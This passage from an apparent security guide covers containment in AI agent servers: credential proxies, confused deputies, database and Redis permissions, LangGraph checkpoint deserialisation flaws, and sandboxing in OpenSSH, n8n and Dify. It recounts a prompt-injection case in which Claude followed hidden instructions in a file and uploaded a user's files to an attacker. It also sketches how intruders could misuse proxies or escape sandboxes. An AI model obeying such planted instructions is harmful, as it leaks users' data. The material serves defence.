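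The healthcare system in *Caging the Agents* instead runs the proxy as a sidecar, an extra container in each worker's pod. Before adding it, the team had found keys in shell start-up files, workspace files and configuration files that any user could read. But containers in a pod share network permissions, so if the sidecar can reach the internet, the agent's container can too. Infisical, which makes secrets-management software, recommends running the proxy on a separate machine in a private network, where only the agents' machines can connect to it.

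### How the documented designs compare

| Design | Where the real credential is | How the operator can restrict its use | What the agent sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| A proxy built from Anthropic's guide | Wherever the operator's proxy keeps it | By endpoint, and further if the chosen proxy allows it | No credential |
| Agent Proxy | A credential store separate from the proxy | By host, path, method and Slack channel | No credential, or placeholder values for AWS |
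| Docker Sandboxes | The host's keychain, or a file if there is none | By domain and sandbox, with network rules for method and path | A placeholder |
| *Caging the Agents* | A sidecar in the worker's pod | By destination, request rate and size | A local address |

Agent Proxy has the most fine-grained controls of the four, but its default is broad. According to Anthropic, when an administrator adds the first credential for a service from the main connectors page, it applies in every Slack channel as soon as they save it. Docker also makes stored keys available to every sandbox by default. It warns that its default list of permitted domains includes `*.googleapis.com`, which covers many services besides AI models.

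Docker's storage for secrets is better suited to a laptop than to a server. Most servers run Linux without a desktop keyring, and on those machines Docker saves the secrets in a file protected only by file permissions. The operator can instead have the proxy fetch them from a password manager or AWS Secrets Manager, or run any other command that prints the secret. That command runs on the host, so Docker advises keeping the program it calls out of any folder the sandbox can write to. Otherwise an intruder in the sandbox could replace the program and run code on the host.

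Where the proxy puts a secret also affects whether an intruder can read it. Docker lets operators define custom secrets for services without built-in support. In one version of Docker's *Manage credentials*, the proxy replaces the placeholder for such a secret anywhere in a request, so an intruder could perhaps post a comment containing the placeholder and read the real key in the published comment. In another version of the page, the proxy follows a safer rule and replaces the placeholder only in specified headers and only over encrypted connections.

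### A company's test of its own proxy

*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the few tests of this design. In the product tested, Corvic Security Vault, the agent's code names a connection, and the vault adds the credential outside the sandbox. All five authors work for Corvic AI, which makes the product, and they ran the tests in their own account.

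Two experiments on September 27, 2026 used connections to outside services, one to GitHub and the other to FRED, an economic data service. They included 16 probes, all of which gave the results predicted in advance. The code made an authenticated GitHub request without holding the key. It found no credential in the 20 environment variables, 12 common file locations or its own prepared request. Three outside services that repeat whatever they receive showed no key, and OpenAI's API rejected a request as unauthenticated. Two cloud metadata addresses didn't respond.

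The perfect score leaves out one failure. FRED requires its key in the web address, but the vault was set to put it in a header, so FRED rejected the request. Kenney and colleagues report the failure but count it as a configuration problem because no key leaked. Only the GitHub connection therefore showed the vault successfully adding a credential.

The study is a useful basic check, but it provides little evidence of how well the vault would withstand a determined attacker. The vault wasn't configured to trust the echo services, so it would not be expected to send them a key. Kenney and colleagues didn't test a trusted destination that an attacker had taken over, or a service that redirects the request elsewhere. They searched for keys by common patterns, which could miss unusual formats, and they didn't verify the vault's encryption, its audit log or the separation between customers.

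Their risk ratings, which are judgements rather than measurements, suggest that a vault helps least when a connection has too many permissions, because it doesn't change what a key is allowed to do. With a vault, the rating for a key pasted into a prompt falls from 25 to 4 on a scale up to 25, but the rating for a connection with too many permissions falls only from 20 to 15.

### The confused deputy

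With the proxy in place, an intruder in the worker can't copy the GitHub key. The intruder can still use it, because the proxy adds the key to any request from the worker that the proxy's rules permit.

By default, Docker Sandboxes connects the sandbox to the host's SSH agent, a program that holds the private keys used to log in to servers and sign code changes. According to Docker's *Isolation layers*, no process in the sandbox can read these keys, but any process can use them through the agent to log in or sign. An intruder could therefore put the developer's genuine signature on a malicious code change.

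A confused deputy is a program that is induced to use its authority for someone who lacks that authority. The name comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler had permission to write to its own directory, which held its usage statistics and also the company's billing file. When a user asked the compiler to write debugging output to a file and gave the billing file's name, the compiler overwrote the billing data.

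In Hardy's example, a compiler had permission to change a file that its user had no right to change. Hardy argues that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own permission and the user's, and no way to specify which it was using for a given file. A credential-injecting proxy has the same weakness. It holds the operator's key and acts on requests from whatever runs in the sandbox, and an intruder's request can look exactly like the agent's.

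Authorized users could also misuse the proxy. Anthropic warns that anyone in a Slack channel can ask Claude to use that channel's credentials, so every member can read or change whatever the connected account can. It recommends using a dedicated account for each service instead of a personal login.

Claude Tag gives each Slack thread its own sandbox, and requests from that sandbox can't carry a credential meant for another channel. When a queue worker serves many users in one process, the proxy can't reliably tell which user a request is for. Even if the worker labels each request with a user's name, an intruder in the worker can write any name. To have the proxy restrict credentials by user, an operator has to give each user's agent a separate process or sandbox that the proxy can identify.

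Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that identifies a resource and gives permission to use it. The compiler would have had one capability for its statistics file and received another from the user for the debugging output. Since the user had no capability for the billing file, the user couldn't have tricked the compiler into writing to it.

*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) applies this idea to agents. Its broker, a Python program of about 160 lines, gives an agent a short-lived token that permits only particular actions. If the agent passes work to another agent, the broker issues a token with the same permissions or fewer, tied to the new agent's identity. Every tool call goes through the broker, which checks the token without using a model.

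In the paper's own test, the broker blocked four attacks that succeeded on an ordinary set-up: a confused deputy, a stolen token, an attempt to gain privileges and a compromised sub-agent. The broker's designers chose these scenarios themselves, so the test is weak evidence, though the mechanism is sound. A hijacked agent can still do everything its own token permits, so the protection depends on somebody choosing narrow permissions for each task.

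### Keys that the intruder brings

An intruder can use a permitted service with their own key, as an outside researcher showed Anthropic with Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office tasks. Cowork's proxy allowed connections to Anthropic's API because the product needs it. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and an attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions and used the key to upload the user's other files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy let the files through because it checked only the destination.

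Anthropic fixed this with a second proxy that decrypts requests to its API and rejects any that don't carry the session token issued to that virtual machine. An agent server's proxy should likewise replace or reject any credential the worker supplies for the services the proxy handles. Docker's proxy overwrites the authentication header when it adds a key to an encrypted request, but Docker says the proxy leaves client-supplied credentials unchanged in unencrypted requests. Blocking unencrypted requests would stop those credentials from getting through.

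### How far rules on requests help

The most direct way to fix the confused deputy problem is to restrict what the proxy will do. Agent Proxy can make a credential read-only, and Docker's *Policy concepts* describes rules that allow only certain methods and paths on a host. Docker checks each request against these rules and blocks any connection it needs to inspect but can't. NVIDIA's OpenShell, an agent sandbox, also blocks uninspected traffic to services with credentials unless the operator explicitly allows it.

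Such a rule might have given PocketOS a key that could manage domains but not delete volumes, which Railway may not have offered. However, the proxy has to tell the two operations apart. Services that use GraphQL, a query language for APIs, usually accept every operation at one path with one method, so a rule that matches only on path and method would permit all of them or none. OpenShell can read the operation's type and name from inside a GraphQL request.

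Read-only access can also block some harmless operations, because they use methods that normally change data. Anthropic notes that cloning a git repository sends a POST request, which its read-only setting refuses. More seriously, an intruder can steal everything a read-only key can read. Method and path rules control which functions the agent can call, but not which records come back. If an agent needs only one project's tickets, the operator has to restrict the account itself to that project.

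Rate and spending limits work best when harm builds up gradually. A daily spending limit on a model key caps the bill an intruder can run up. A limit of 60 requests a minute does much less to protect a customer database, since it still allows 86,400 requests a day. Neither limit would have protected PocketOS, whose agent did the damage with a single deletion. The proxy in *Caging the Agents* also limits the size of requests, which slows large uploads but not the theft of a password.

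The proxy can hold a destructive call until a person approves it, but the approval has to be specific to that call. In Docker's system, approving an MCP tool call works this way, whereas approving a network destination also permits later connections to it until somebody removes the rule.

People also stop reading prompts if they see too many. Anthropic found that Claude Code's users approved about 93 percent of prompts. It now offers a model that makes some of these decisions, but the model lets through roughly 17 percent of the actions it should stop. Human approval therefore seems worth using only for rare and clearly harmful requests, such as deleting a production database. If nobody is available to approve a request, as may happen when an agent runs overnight, the proxy should refuse it.

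For an agent server, the operator should start with an account that has narrow permissions at the service, then add method and path rules at the proxy. Limits and approvals can cover the remaining dangerous operations. An intruder can still misuse any access the agents need, for example by posting a misleading comment through a key that must allow comments.

### Keys that come back in responses

A service's response can leak the credential to the agent. For example, if an error message repeats the headers of the request that caused it, the agent receives the key that the proxy added.

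According to Docker, when its proxy adds a custom secret, it searches the response for that secret, including three common encoded forms, and masks any match. It refuses partial responses and those in an encoding it can't read. But it doesn't inspect WebSocket messages, which carry continuous two-way communication, and it could miss a secret that a service splits across several fields. The filter also covers only custom secrets, not the built-in connections to services such as GitHub and OpenAI. The competing secrets tool varlock advertises its own masking of responses in its *Docker Sandboxes* documentation.

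Masking can't hide a key that the proxy doesn't recognise as a secret. Many services let an authenticated client create another key or exchange its login for a new token. An intruder could request one through the proxy and read it in the response. Docker handles some of these exchanges on the host, but software packages for its sandboxes can turn this protection off and receive the real token. The operator should block requests that create keys, or use an account that isn't allowed to create them.

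### The proxy as a target

The keys were previously spread across many workers, but the proxy keeps them in one place. LiteLLM, the library whose poisoned releases stole secrets in March 2026, also comes as a proxy server that holds model providers' keys, and Anthropic's guide lists it as one option. In April, LiteLLM disclosed CVE-2026-42208, an SQL injection flaw in the code that checks callers' keys. In an SQL injection, a database treats part of a request as a command.

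OSV's *LiteLLM* describes a flaw that let attackers read the proxy's database without logging in, and may have let them change it and gain access to the credentials the proxy managed. The flaw affected versions from 1.81.16 until the fix in 1.83.7. ThaiCERT's *SQL Injection Vulnerability Found in LiteLLM* (2026), an alert from Thailand's cybersecurity response team, cites Sysdig's finding that attackers tried to exploit the flaw within about 36 hours after it appeared in a public advisory database.

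Placing such a proxy on a private network would have kept outsiders out, but not an intruder already in an agent server, because the server must be able to connect to the proxy. That intruder could have used the flaw to steal the keys of every agent behind the proxy. Keeping the credentials in a separate store, as Agent Proxy does, reduces this risk if the store releases one credential at a time and records each request.

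Anthropic found that its established isolation software, including gVisor and seccomp, held up but the proxy it built itself failed, so it advises caution with custom components. LiteLLM's flaw shows that wide use alone is not a reason to rely on a product. A small proxy that has few features, is updated promptly and has no public address is probably the better choice.

### Connections these proxies can't authenticate

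Anthropic's *How agent identity works* states that Agent Proxy carries only HTTP and HTTPS, so SSH and native database protocols can't pass through it. Docker's proxy forwards other TCP traffic to permitted destinations, but Docker says only the part that handles web requests adds credentials.

An operator can use a proxy of this kind to take the model keys and most tool credentials out of a queue worker, but the worker still has to log in to PostgreSQL and Redis itself. An intruder in the worker can use those logins to access every user's conversations and checkpoints.

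## Databases, caches and queues

The operator has to leave the queue worker's connections to PostgreSQL and Redis open. Both stores can still act as privilege boundaries, because they can restrict what a login may do and enforce those restrictions in their own processes.

### The worker's PostgreSQL login

PostgreSQL calls its accounts roles. An ordinary role can do only what it has been granted permission to do, usually table by table. A superuser skips almost every permission check and can also read files and start programs on the machine that runs the database. An intruder who finds a superuser's password in a worker can therefore run code on a second machine. Operators can easily give every worker a superuser login by mistake, because the official PostgreSQL container image makes the account named in its settings a superuser, and copying that account's password into the agent server's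 settings exposes it to all the workers.

The operator should instead create two ordinary roles. One owns the tables, and the operator uses it only for upgrades that change their structure. The workers use the other, which can read, add, change and delete rows. An intruder with the workers' role can't remove a table, turn off its protections or attach a trigger (code that the database runs whenever somebody changes the table). The intruder can still delete every row, so the operator also needs backups that the workers' role can't reach.

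LangChain's Agent Server has no separate setting for the owner's role. *Self-hosted Agent Server environment variables* lists one PostgreSQL address, `POSTGRES_URI_CUSTOM`, for the whole server. An operator could start each new version once with the owner's login, let it make its changes, and restart it with the weaker role's login. This needs testing on a copy of the database first, because the server may fail if it tries to change a table under the weaker role.

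Several deployments can share one PostgreSQL instance, but LangChain's *Self-hosted platform features* requires a separate database for each. Separate databases alone don't keep an intruder out, because PostgreSQL roles belong to the whole instance and any of them can connect to a new database by default. If two deployments log in with the same role, an intruder in one can read the other's data. Each deployment needs its own role, and the operator should revoke the default permission that lets every role connect.

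The server can also log in with short-lived cloud identity tokens instead of a password, but the role has the same permissions either way.

### Row-level security and who names the user

Table permissions cannot separate users, because one table holds everyone's conversations. PostgreSQL's row-level security can restrict access to individual rows. The operator attaches a policy to a table, and the database adds the policy's condition to every query. A typical condition is `user_id = current_setting('app.user_id')`. The server sets `app.user_id` to the ID of the user it is serving, so a query for all conversations returns only that user's.

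This works well against ordinary bugs, such as a query that a programmer forgot to filter by user. Superusers bypass the policies, and so do table owners unless the operator forces the policies on them, which is another reason the workers should not own the tables.

A row-level security policy that relies on `app.user_id` gives no protection after code execution. The server sets that value, so an intruder in the worker can change it to each user in turn and read their rows. Giving each user a separate database role doesn't help if the worker's login can switch to all of them.

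To fix this, the database must get the user's identity from something the worker can't forge. The worker can pass the database a token that names the user and is signed by the company's login service, and the policy can check the signature before accepting the name. Alternatively, a broker outside the worker can check the user's token and issue a temporary database login for that user alone.

| How the database learns who the user is | Whose rows an intruder in the worker can read |
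|---|---|
| The worker sets a variable | Everybody's |
| The worker switches to the user's role | Everybody's, if its login can switch to every role |
| The database checks a signed token | Those of each user whose token passes through the worker |
| A broker issues a login for one run, in a process that serves only that run | Those of that run's user |

The number of users who share a process matters as much as the token. According to LangChain's list of settings, a queue worker executes up to 10 runs at once by default, so an intruder could immediately take up to 10 users' tokens. Lowering the limit to one run wouldn't be enough, because the same process would then serve the next user. A small dispatcher would have to take runs from the queue and start a fresh process for each, with only that user's token. Scheduled jobs would still need a longer-lived credential.

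An unmodified Agent Server doesn't work this way. An operator who can't rebuild it can give each large customer a separate deployment with its own database and role. This costs more and doesn't separate users within a customer, but the database keeps customers apart whatever the worker sends it. Separate deployments are probably the better choice for most operators of LangChain's server.

### What a Redis login should permit

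LangChain's agent server has kept its queue of runs in Redis since version 0.8.0, along with the signals and retry counter mentioned in LangChain's older description. Since version 0.19.0rc1, it has also stored the streaming output of every run there, by default until 120 seconds after the last event in the thread. An intruder with full access to Redis could read what agents are telling users, and could probably insert false output or cancel other users' runs.

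A newly installed Redis has a single account, called `default`, with every permission and no password. LangChain's server will connect to a Redis that doesn't require authentication, so an operator can leave these defaults in place without noticing.

Since version 6, Redis has had access control lists, which limit the commands each account may run, the keys it may use, and the message channels it may publish to or read. An agent server's account could be limited to keys and channels whose names start with `agent-a:`. Commands that erase the whole store or change its configuration take no key name, so a key pattern doesn't restrict them and the operator has to disable them separately. The operator can find out which commands the agent server needs by recording its traffic on a test instance. Creating a restricted account achieves little until the operator also disables the `default` account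 or gives it a password the agent server doesn't have.

### Sharing one Redis among deployments

LangChain documents two ways for deployments to share a Redis instance, neither of which restricts access. Each deployment can use a different database number or add its own prefix to its key names through the `REDIS_KEY_PREFIX` setting.

A Redis database number only selects the set of keys a connection is using, and a client can change it with one command. Redis can limit an account to a particular number, but it has deprecated that kind of rule, and the operator would also have to block the commands that copy or move data between databases. Redis also ignores database numbers in Pub/Sub, its broadcast system. Before version 0.19, the agent server sent agents' output through Pub/Sub by default, so an intruder in one deployment could listen to another's output even if the two used different database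 numbers.

A prefix alone is just as weak, because the server adds it and an intruder can use a different one. An access control list can enforce the prefix by restricting each deployment's account to its own.

LangChain's *Streaming Failures When Using Shared Custom Redis Instances* describes deployments that accidentally shared one numbered Redis database. They consumed each other's streamed messages, and users received only keep-alive signals. LangChain recommends separate database numbers over prefixes to prevent these collisions. That is sensible for servers that behave as intended, but prefixes with an access control list are better against an intruder, provided the operator checks that the prefix covers channels as well as keys.

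Separate Redis instances are safer still. LangChain's control plane creates one for each deployment unless the operator supplies one, so deployments share an instance only if the operator chooses that setup. Separating deployments by database number isn't possible on Redis Cluster, which supports only database 0.

### From a cache login to code on its host

Redis lets clients send scripts written in Lua and runs them in a sandbox inside its own process. In October 2025 Redis disclosed CVE-2025-49844, a memory error in the Lua engine that it rated 10 out of 10 for severity. The error had been in the code for about 13 years. An attacker who could log in and run a script could use it to escape the sandbox and execute any program with the Redis process's privileges.

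The security firm Wiz, which found the flaw, counted about 330,000 Redis instances exposed to the internet, roughly 60,000 of them without a password. Keeping Redis off the internet doesn't protect it from an intruder in a queue worker, who already has the login and a permitted connection.

An attacker who controls the Redis process can bypass its access control lists and read the data of every deployment that shares it. This is the strongest reason to give each deployment a separate instance. Because an intruder may take over Redis, it is also safer to run it without root privileges, credentials for other systems or permission to open outbound connections.

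Redis fixed the flaw in versions 6.2.20, 7.2.11, 7.4.6, 8.0.4 and 8.2.2. Valkey, a fork of Redis that LangChain also supports, needed its own fix. Operators who couldn't update immediately could block the attack by denying accounts the commands that run scripts. If an account didn't need those commands, limiting it to the ones it did need would have blocked the attack even before the flaw was discovered.

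### How stored data turns back into code

A worker saves an agent's state by serialising it, or turning the objects in memory into bytes. To resume the run, a worker reads the bytes and rebuilds the objects. Plain text and numbers are harmless to rebuild, but some formats can also store the name of a Python type or function and the values to pass to it, which the loader calls when it reads the data. If an attacker can write that data, the loader may run the attacker's code. Security researchers call this unsafe deserialisation.

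Tampering with checkpoints matters most when the attacker starts in a part of the system with less authority than the worker. The API server in LangChain's design can write to PostgreSQL but doesn't need the model keys or tool credentials. An intruder there could alter a checkpoint, wait for a worker to load it, and gain access to everything the worker holds. The same might be possible for someone with a leaked database password or an intruder in another deployment that shares the cache.

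An intruder who can alter checkpoints can also survive a clean-up. If the operator replaces a compromised worker, the new one may load an altered checkpoint. This can happen automatically, because the server requeues a run after certain failures and resumes it from its last checkpoint. The operator should therefore treat every checkpoint written since the intrusion began as suspect.

Operators can create another path of this kind by adding shared storage. LangChain mounts a deployment's extra storage volumes into both the API server and the queue workers, so an intruder in the API server may be able to change any code or settings the workers load from those volumes.

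### The LangGraph flaws of 2025 and 2026

LangGraph, the LangChain library for building the agents that Agent Server runs, has had several flaws of this kind. It saves checkpoints through a component called a checkpointer, which has versions for different databases.

| Flaw | Class | What the attacker needs | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-67644 | SQL injection in the SQLite checkpointer | An application that lets users choose how to filter past checkpoints | `langgraph-checkpoint-sqlite` 3.0.1 |
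| CVE-2026-27022 | Query injection in the Redis checkpointer | The same, with Redis | `langgraph-checkpoint-redis` 1.0.2 |
| CVE-2026-28277 | Unsafe loading of checkpoints in msgpack, a compact binary format | Control of the checkpoint data that a worker loads | `langgraph` 1.0.10, which adds an optional list of permitted types |
| CVE-2026-48775 | Unsafe loading of checkpoints in JSON, a text format | Write access to stored checkpoints | `langgraph-checkpoint` 4.1.1 |
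| GHSA-mhr3-j7m5-c7c9 | Unsafe loading of cached values | Write access to the cache, in an application that has turned caching on | `langgraph-checkpoint` 4.0.0 |

*From SQLi to RCE* (Porat, 2026), a report for the security company Check Point, describes the first three. The checkpointer for SQLite, a database that keeps its data in a single file, put part of a user's filter directly into the database query. An attacker could therefore make the query return an invented checkpoint, which the server then loaded in the unsafe way described by CVE-2026-28277. Together the two flaws let an outsider who had never had access to the database execute code.

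LangChain received the reports on November 19, 2025 and fixed the SQLite injection three weeks later, which broke the chain. The Redis fix followed on February 20, 2026, and the msgpack change on March 5. The Hacker News (2026) lists 1.0.1 as the fixed version of the JavaScript package for Redis, but Porat recommends 1.0.2, so operators should install 1.0.2 or later.

The chain worked only against applications that used the SQLite checkpointer and passed users' filters to the function that lists past checkpoints. According to Porat, LangChain's managed service was not vulnerable, because it runs PostgreSQL. A self-hosted Agent Server also uses PostgreSQL by default, so developers who had put LangGraph into their own servers were probably most at risk.

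PostgreSQL users were still exposed to the unsafe loading. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2573* (2026), the full advisory for CVE-2026-48775, states that the PostgreSQL checkpointer uses the same default serialiser as the SQLite one. Anyone who could write to the checkpoint tables could have exploited it without any injection. Porat also found places where the PostgreSQL checkpointer inserted values directly into queries, and worked with LangChain to correct them.

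The cache flaw came from pickle, a Python format that can call functions by design. LangGraph's cache fell back to pickle when its usual format couldn't store a value. OSV's *GHSA-mhr3-j7m5-c7c9* (2026) gives a Redis instance with weak or no authentication as an example of a cache an attacker could write to. The Zero Day Initiative, whose researchers found the flaw, says in *LangChain LangGraph BaseCache Deserialization of Untrusted Data Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) that an attacker needs no authentication, but LangChain's severity rating is based on an attacker with high privileges. Which is right depends on whether the operator has protected the cache with a password.

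### LangChain's view of the risk

LangChain calls both checkpoint-loading flaws defence-in-depth issues, meaning they weaken a second barrier that matters only once the first has failed. In its advisory for CVE-2026-28277, in GCVE's *GHSA-G48C-2WQR-H844* (2026), it argues that an attacker who can write to the checkpoint store has usually caused a serious incident already. It also says that it knew of no attacks and no practical way to exploit the flaw in existing deployments, and that typical hosted configurations prevent tampering with the store.

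This seems reasonable for the managed service, but the advisory's precondition was too strong for self-hosted servers that still ran the old SQLite package. According to the advisory, the attacker must be able to write checkpoint data to the store, but Porat's chain put the invented checkpoint into the query's result without storing it. An operator of such a server who read only the advisory would have underestimated the danger. The description did fit up-to-date servers, because LangChain had released the fix for that package three months earlier.

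The label also understates how much these flaws matter for containment, because an operator planning for an intruder in the API server has already assumed the serious incident. The extra harm, according to LangChain's own advisory, is that an attacker with write access to the store can run code in the worker, with its environment variables and cloud credentials.

### Safe formats and lists of permitted types

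The simplest remedy is to store only plain data, such as text, numbers and lists, and have the application rebuild its own objects from it. Choosing JSON doesn't guarantee this, because a JSON loader can also rebuild custom Python objects. GitLab's *CVE-2025-64439* (2025) describes a code-execution flaw of this kind in LangGraph's JSON loading, which LangChain fixed in version 3.0 of the checkpoint package. The later CVE-2026-48775 also involved JSON loading that rebuilt custom objects.

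LangChain offers a list of permitted types for msgpack. If the operator sets `LANGGRAPH_STRICT_MSGPACK` to `true`, the loader rebuilds only a built-in set of safe types, such as dates and file paths, and the types that the agent's definition declares. LangGraph works out the declared types automatically when it prepares the agent.

This protection is off by default, even in versions that count as fixed. LangChain's *langgraph-checkpoint 4.3.2* (2026), released on November 14, still allows any Python type found in a checkpoint, though LangChain advises turning on strict mode for new applications. Without strict mode, the loader logs a warning about an unfamiliar type but still loads it. If an operator installed every update but changed no settings, the worker would still run code from an altered checkpoint.

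LangChain probably left strict mode off to avoid breaking existing agents. A developer who integrates LangGraph with UiPath, an automation product, explains in *[Feature Request] Wire allowed_msgpack_modules in langgraph.json* that supplying a list also turns on strict mode, and any type missing from the list comes back as a plain dictionary instead of the expected object. An agent may then fail halfway through a long task. The warning sog quotes in *How to register type in langgraph* says a future version will block unregistered types.

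Strict mode has gaps too. LangGraph may skip the list, with only a warning, if a checkpointer doesn't support it, and a developer's custom loading code can bypass it. The setting's name also has to be exact. The same forum user tried a similarly named variable that LangGraph doesn't read, with no effect. A good test is to save a harmless unlisted type and confirm that the loader doesn't rebuild it.

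### Signed checkpoints

Even a safe loader will accept a checkpoint with false contents. An intruder with write access could add instructions to an agent's conversation history, or perhaps change a tool call awaiting approval. The worker would load the altered data as ordinary text and act on it.

Workers can detect tampering with stored checkpoints by signing them. The worker computes a signature from the checkpoint's bytes and a secret key, and stores the signature with the checkpoint. Before loading a checkpoint, a worker recomputes the signature and rejects the checkpoint if the result doesn't match the stored signature. Someone who can write to the database but doesn't have the key can't produce a valid signature. The signature should also cover the thread's identity and the checkpoint's place in the sequence, or an attacker could copy a genuine checkpoint into another thread. Restoring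 an old state of the same thread is harder to prevent, because the old signature remains valid. The worker would need a record, outside the attacker's control, of which checkpoint is the latest.

The closest feature to tamper detection that LangChain documents is encryption. According to LangChain's *Add encryption at rest*, the server encrypts its checkpoints if an operator sets one key, `LANGGRAPH_AES_KEY`. Encryption detects changes only if the method includes an authentication check. The guide doesn't say whether the built-in option includes one, or whether the server rejects unencrypted checkpoints.

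The guide's examples of custom encryption are clearer. They use Fernet and the AWS Encryption SDK, which both detect alterations, and they can give each customer a separate key. But neither example ties a checkpoint to its thread, so an attacker could still move a checkpoint between the same customer's threads. The examples also accept unencrypted values in the metadata fields to support older records, so an attacker could replace an encrypted value with a plain one.

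Separate keys don't protect customers from an intruder in the worker, who can read all the Fernet keys from the environment variables or, in the AWS version, ask AWS to decrypt any customer's data.

Signing checkpoints can stop an intruder in the database, the cache or another deployment from getting into a worker, as long as none of those systems has the signing key. The API server is harder to guard against if it has to create or change checkpoints, because it then needs that key. If it only reads them, it can hold a separate key that checks signatures but can't forge them. The worker still has to sign its own checkpoints, so an intruder there can produce false ones with valid signatures unless the signing key is kept in a separate process from the agents' code.

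## Separating the part that runs code from the part that holds authority

The signing key and the database login are safest in a process that never runs the agents' code. A credential-injecting proxy usually can't handle the database login. Privilege separation splits a program into a small process that holds the authority and a larger one that does the risky work with almost no authority. The best-known example is OpenSSH, the program most Linux servers use for remote login.

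### How OpenSSH divides its server

An OpenSSH server needs root authority for a few jobs, such as signing with the server's private key or opening a terminal for a user who logs in. It used to keep that authority for the whole connection, so a mistake almost anywhere in its code could let an attacker become root. In *Preventing Privilege Escalation* (2003), Provos, Friedl and Honeyman describe how they split the server.

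For each connection, a privileged process called the monitor starts a child process. The child switches to an otherwise unused account and makes an empty directory the root of its file system. It then handles all the network traffic, and sends the monitor a request whenever it needs something privileged. The monitor accepts only the requests in a short table, which changes as the login proceeds:

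1. At the start, the child can request the parameters for agreeing on encryption keys and a signature that proves the server's identity, each only once.
2. Once the keys are agreed, it can only ask whether a given user may log in.
3. It can then submit that user's password or other proof for the monitor to check.
4. After a successful login, the monitor replaces the child with one that runs under the user's own account and can request little more than a terminal and new encryption keys.

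If the child sends any other request, the monitor shuts down. The child never receives the private key, because the monitor does the signing. In step 4, the new child, rather than the monitor, unpacks the old child's data, so damaged data can't harm the monitor.

After the split, two thirds of OpenSSH's code ran without privileges. Provos and colleagues list five serious flaws in earlier versions that the split would have contained. One was in zlib, an external compression library, so an audit of OpenSSH's own code could not have found it. The split increased the average login time from 0.767 to 0.774 seconds. OpenSSH has since made privilege separation mandatory.

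The split doesn't stop an intruder in the child from opening network connections, using up the machine's resources or sending the monitor malformed requests. It also relies on the kernel to keep the processes apart.

### Where the line falls in an agent server

In an agent server, the queue worker can act as the monitor and a code runner as the child. The code runner is a separate process or container that executes generated or user-supplied code. The worker sends it a program and input, and gets the output back. For simple jobs, the runner doesn't need to request anything from the worker, so its table of permitted requests can be empty.

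The runner's output is harder to handle than anything OpenSSH's monitor receives, such as a password, which the monitor can check. The worker usually can't tell whether a program's output is true, and it passes that output to a model. An intruder in the runner can therefore write text that leads the model to misuse the worker's tools, which is another case of the confused deputy problem.

A separate code runner also helps only if the intruder starts inside it. OpenSSH puts the code that handles network traffic on the unprivileged side, whereas many agent servers leave that work to processes that hold credentials. A separate runner wouldn't have protected against the Ni8mare flaw, for example, because the flaw let outsiders read files from the main n8n server. Some newer designs protect against more of these attacks by moving the whole agent to the unprivileged side.

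### n8n's task runners

n8n users can write JavaScript or Python in a workflow step called the Code node. In version 1, with task runners turned off, n8n runs this code inside its main process. n8n's *Set up task runners* describes the alternative. A runner connects to a broker inside n8n, picks up a task, executes the code and sends back the result.

In internal mode, n8n starts the runner as a child process under n8n's own user account. This resembles OpenSSH's design but omits its most important step, which is switching the child to a different account. n8n calls the mode "insecure by design" and warns that code which escapes the runner's sandbox can read everything n8n can, including stored credentials. n8n deprecated the mode in version 3.0, but its *Task runners* still lists it as the default, so an operator who doesn't choose a mode gets internal mode and a warning in the log.

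In external mode, the runner is in a separate container. A small launcher there starts the runner when there is work and stops it after 15 seconds without any. The launcher gives the runner only the environment variables listed in its configuration, and the container holds a token for connecting to the broker. Code that escapes the runner's sandbox can't read n8n's files or memory.

Code in the runner may still be able to reach n8n's database, because neither an ordinary Compose file nor a shared Kubernetes pod separates the runner's network from n8n's. n8n's *Harden task runners* recommends an image without a shell, an unprivileged account, a read-only file system and an AppArmor rule that blocks reading environment variables through the kernel's process files. It calls external runners "fully isolated" but gives no advice on the network rules an operator would need to isolate them fully.

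Another weakness is that one runner handles up to 10 JavaScript tasks or 5 Python tasks at once, so different users' code can run side by side. On a busy server, the runner may never be idle for 15 seconds, so it keeps running. An intruder who breaks out of the language sandbox could then read other users' data as it arrives. With the broker's token, the intruder could probably also register another runner and receive tasks through it.

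### Dify's sandbox and proxy

Dify is an open-source platform for building AI applications. In *Introducing DifySandbox*, Yeuoly explains why Dify's developers decided against starting a new container for each piece of code. Each start took more than a second, so a workflow with ten code steps would lose over ten seconds. This approach would also have required mounting the Docker socket in Dify's API container, which is risky.

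Dify instead keeps one sandbox container running and starts a process in it for each request. The process runs under an unprivileged account with its own directory as the root of its file system, and seccomp restricts it to a list of permitted system calls. The container is on an internal network that connects to the outside through a proxy. Yeuoly wanted the design to protect Dify's core resources even if somebody got past the sandbox.

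According to Dify's *Environment Variables*, code in the sandbox can connect directly to the API, the workers and the service that runs plugins, because they share a network by default. The code can reach the internet only through a proxy, which blocks requests to private addresses, but these direct connections bypass the proxy. Dify warns that marking a Docker network as internal doesn't stop them, and leaves operators to isolate the sandbox themselves.

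The sandbox container can also hold secrets it doesn't need. Dify tells operators to put shared credentials, including the plugin service's key, in `docker/.env`, and Compose passes that file to the code sandbox, so the container can hold a key to a service it can reach. The restrictions on each process may hide the key from users' code, but code that got past them could probably read it. Dify gives the same reason for keeping another secret, a value it mixes into members' passwords, out of this file.

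Packaging can reduce this separation further. Unraid's *dify-aio*, a community package for home servers, puts Dify's API, workers, sandbox, proxy, PostgreSQL and Redis in a single container. Only the restrictions on each process then keep a user's code from reaching the database.

Dify's newer Agent feature runs shell commands in another sandbox, which reports to the agent backend service. The port the sandbox uses for this also accepts requests to start agent runs. A token protects those requests, but Dify ships it with a publicly known default, so code in the sandbox could start runs if nobody replaces the default. The token for the sandbox is safer because it has no default and neither service starts without it.

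The paid version for Kubernetes has a stronger design. In Dify's *Agent Sandbox Deployment*, each session gets its own pod, which Dify removes by default after 6 idle minutes or 30 minutes in total. The default network policy allows connections to the agent backend, a proxy, name servers and the public internet, but not to Dify's API. The service that requests sandboxes can only claim those made from a template. A separate controller creates the pods, so the service doesn't need, or have, permission to create pods or read secrets.

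### GitHub Agentic Workflows

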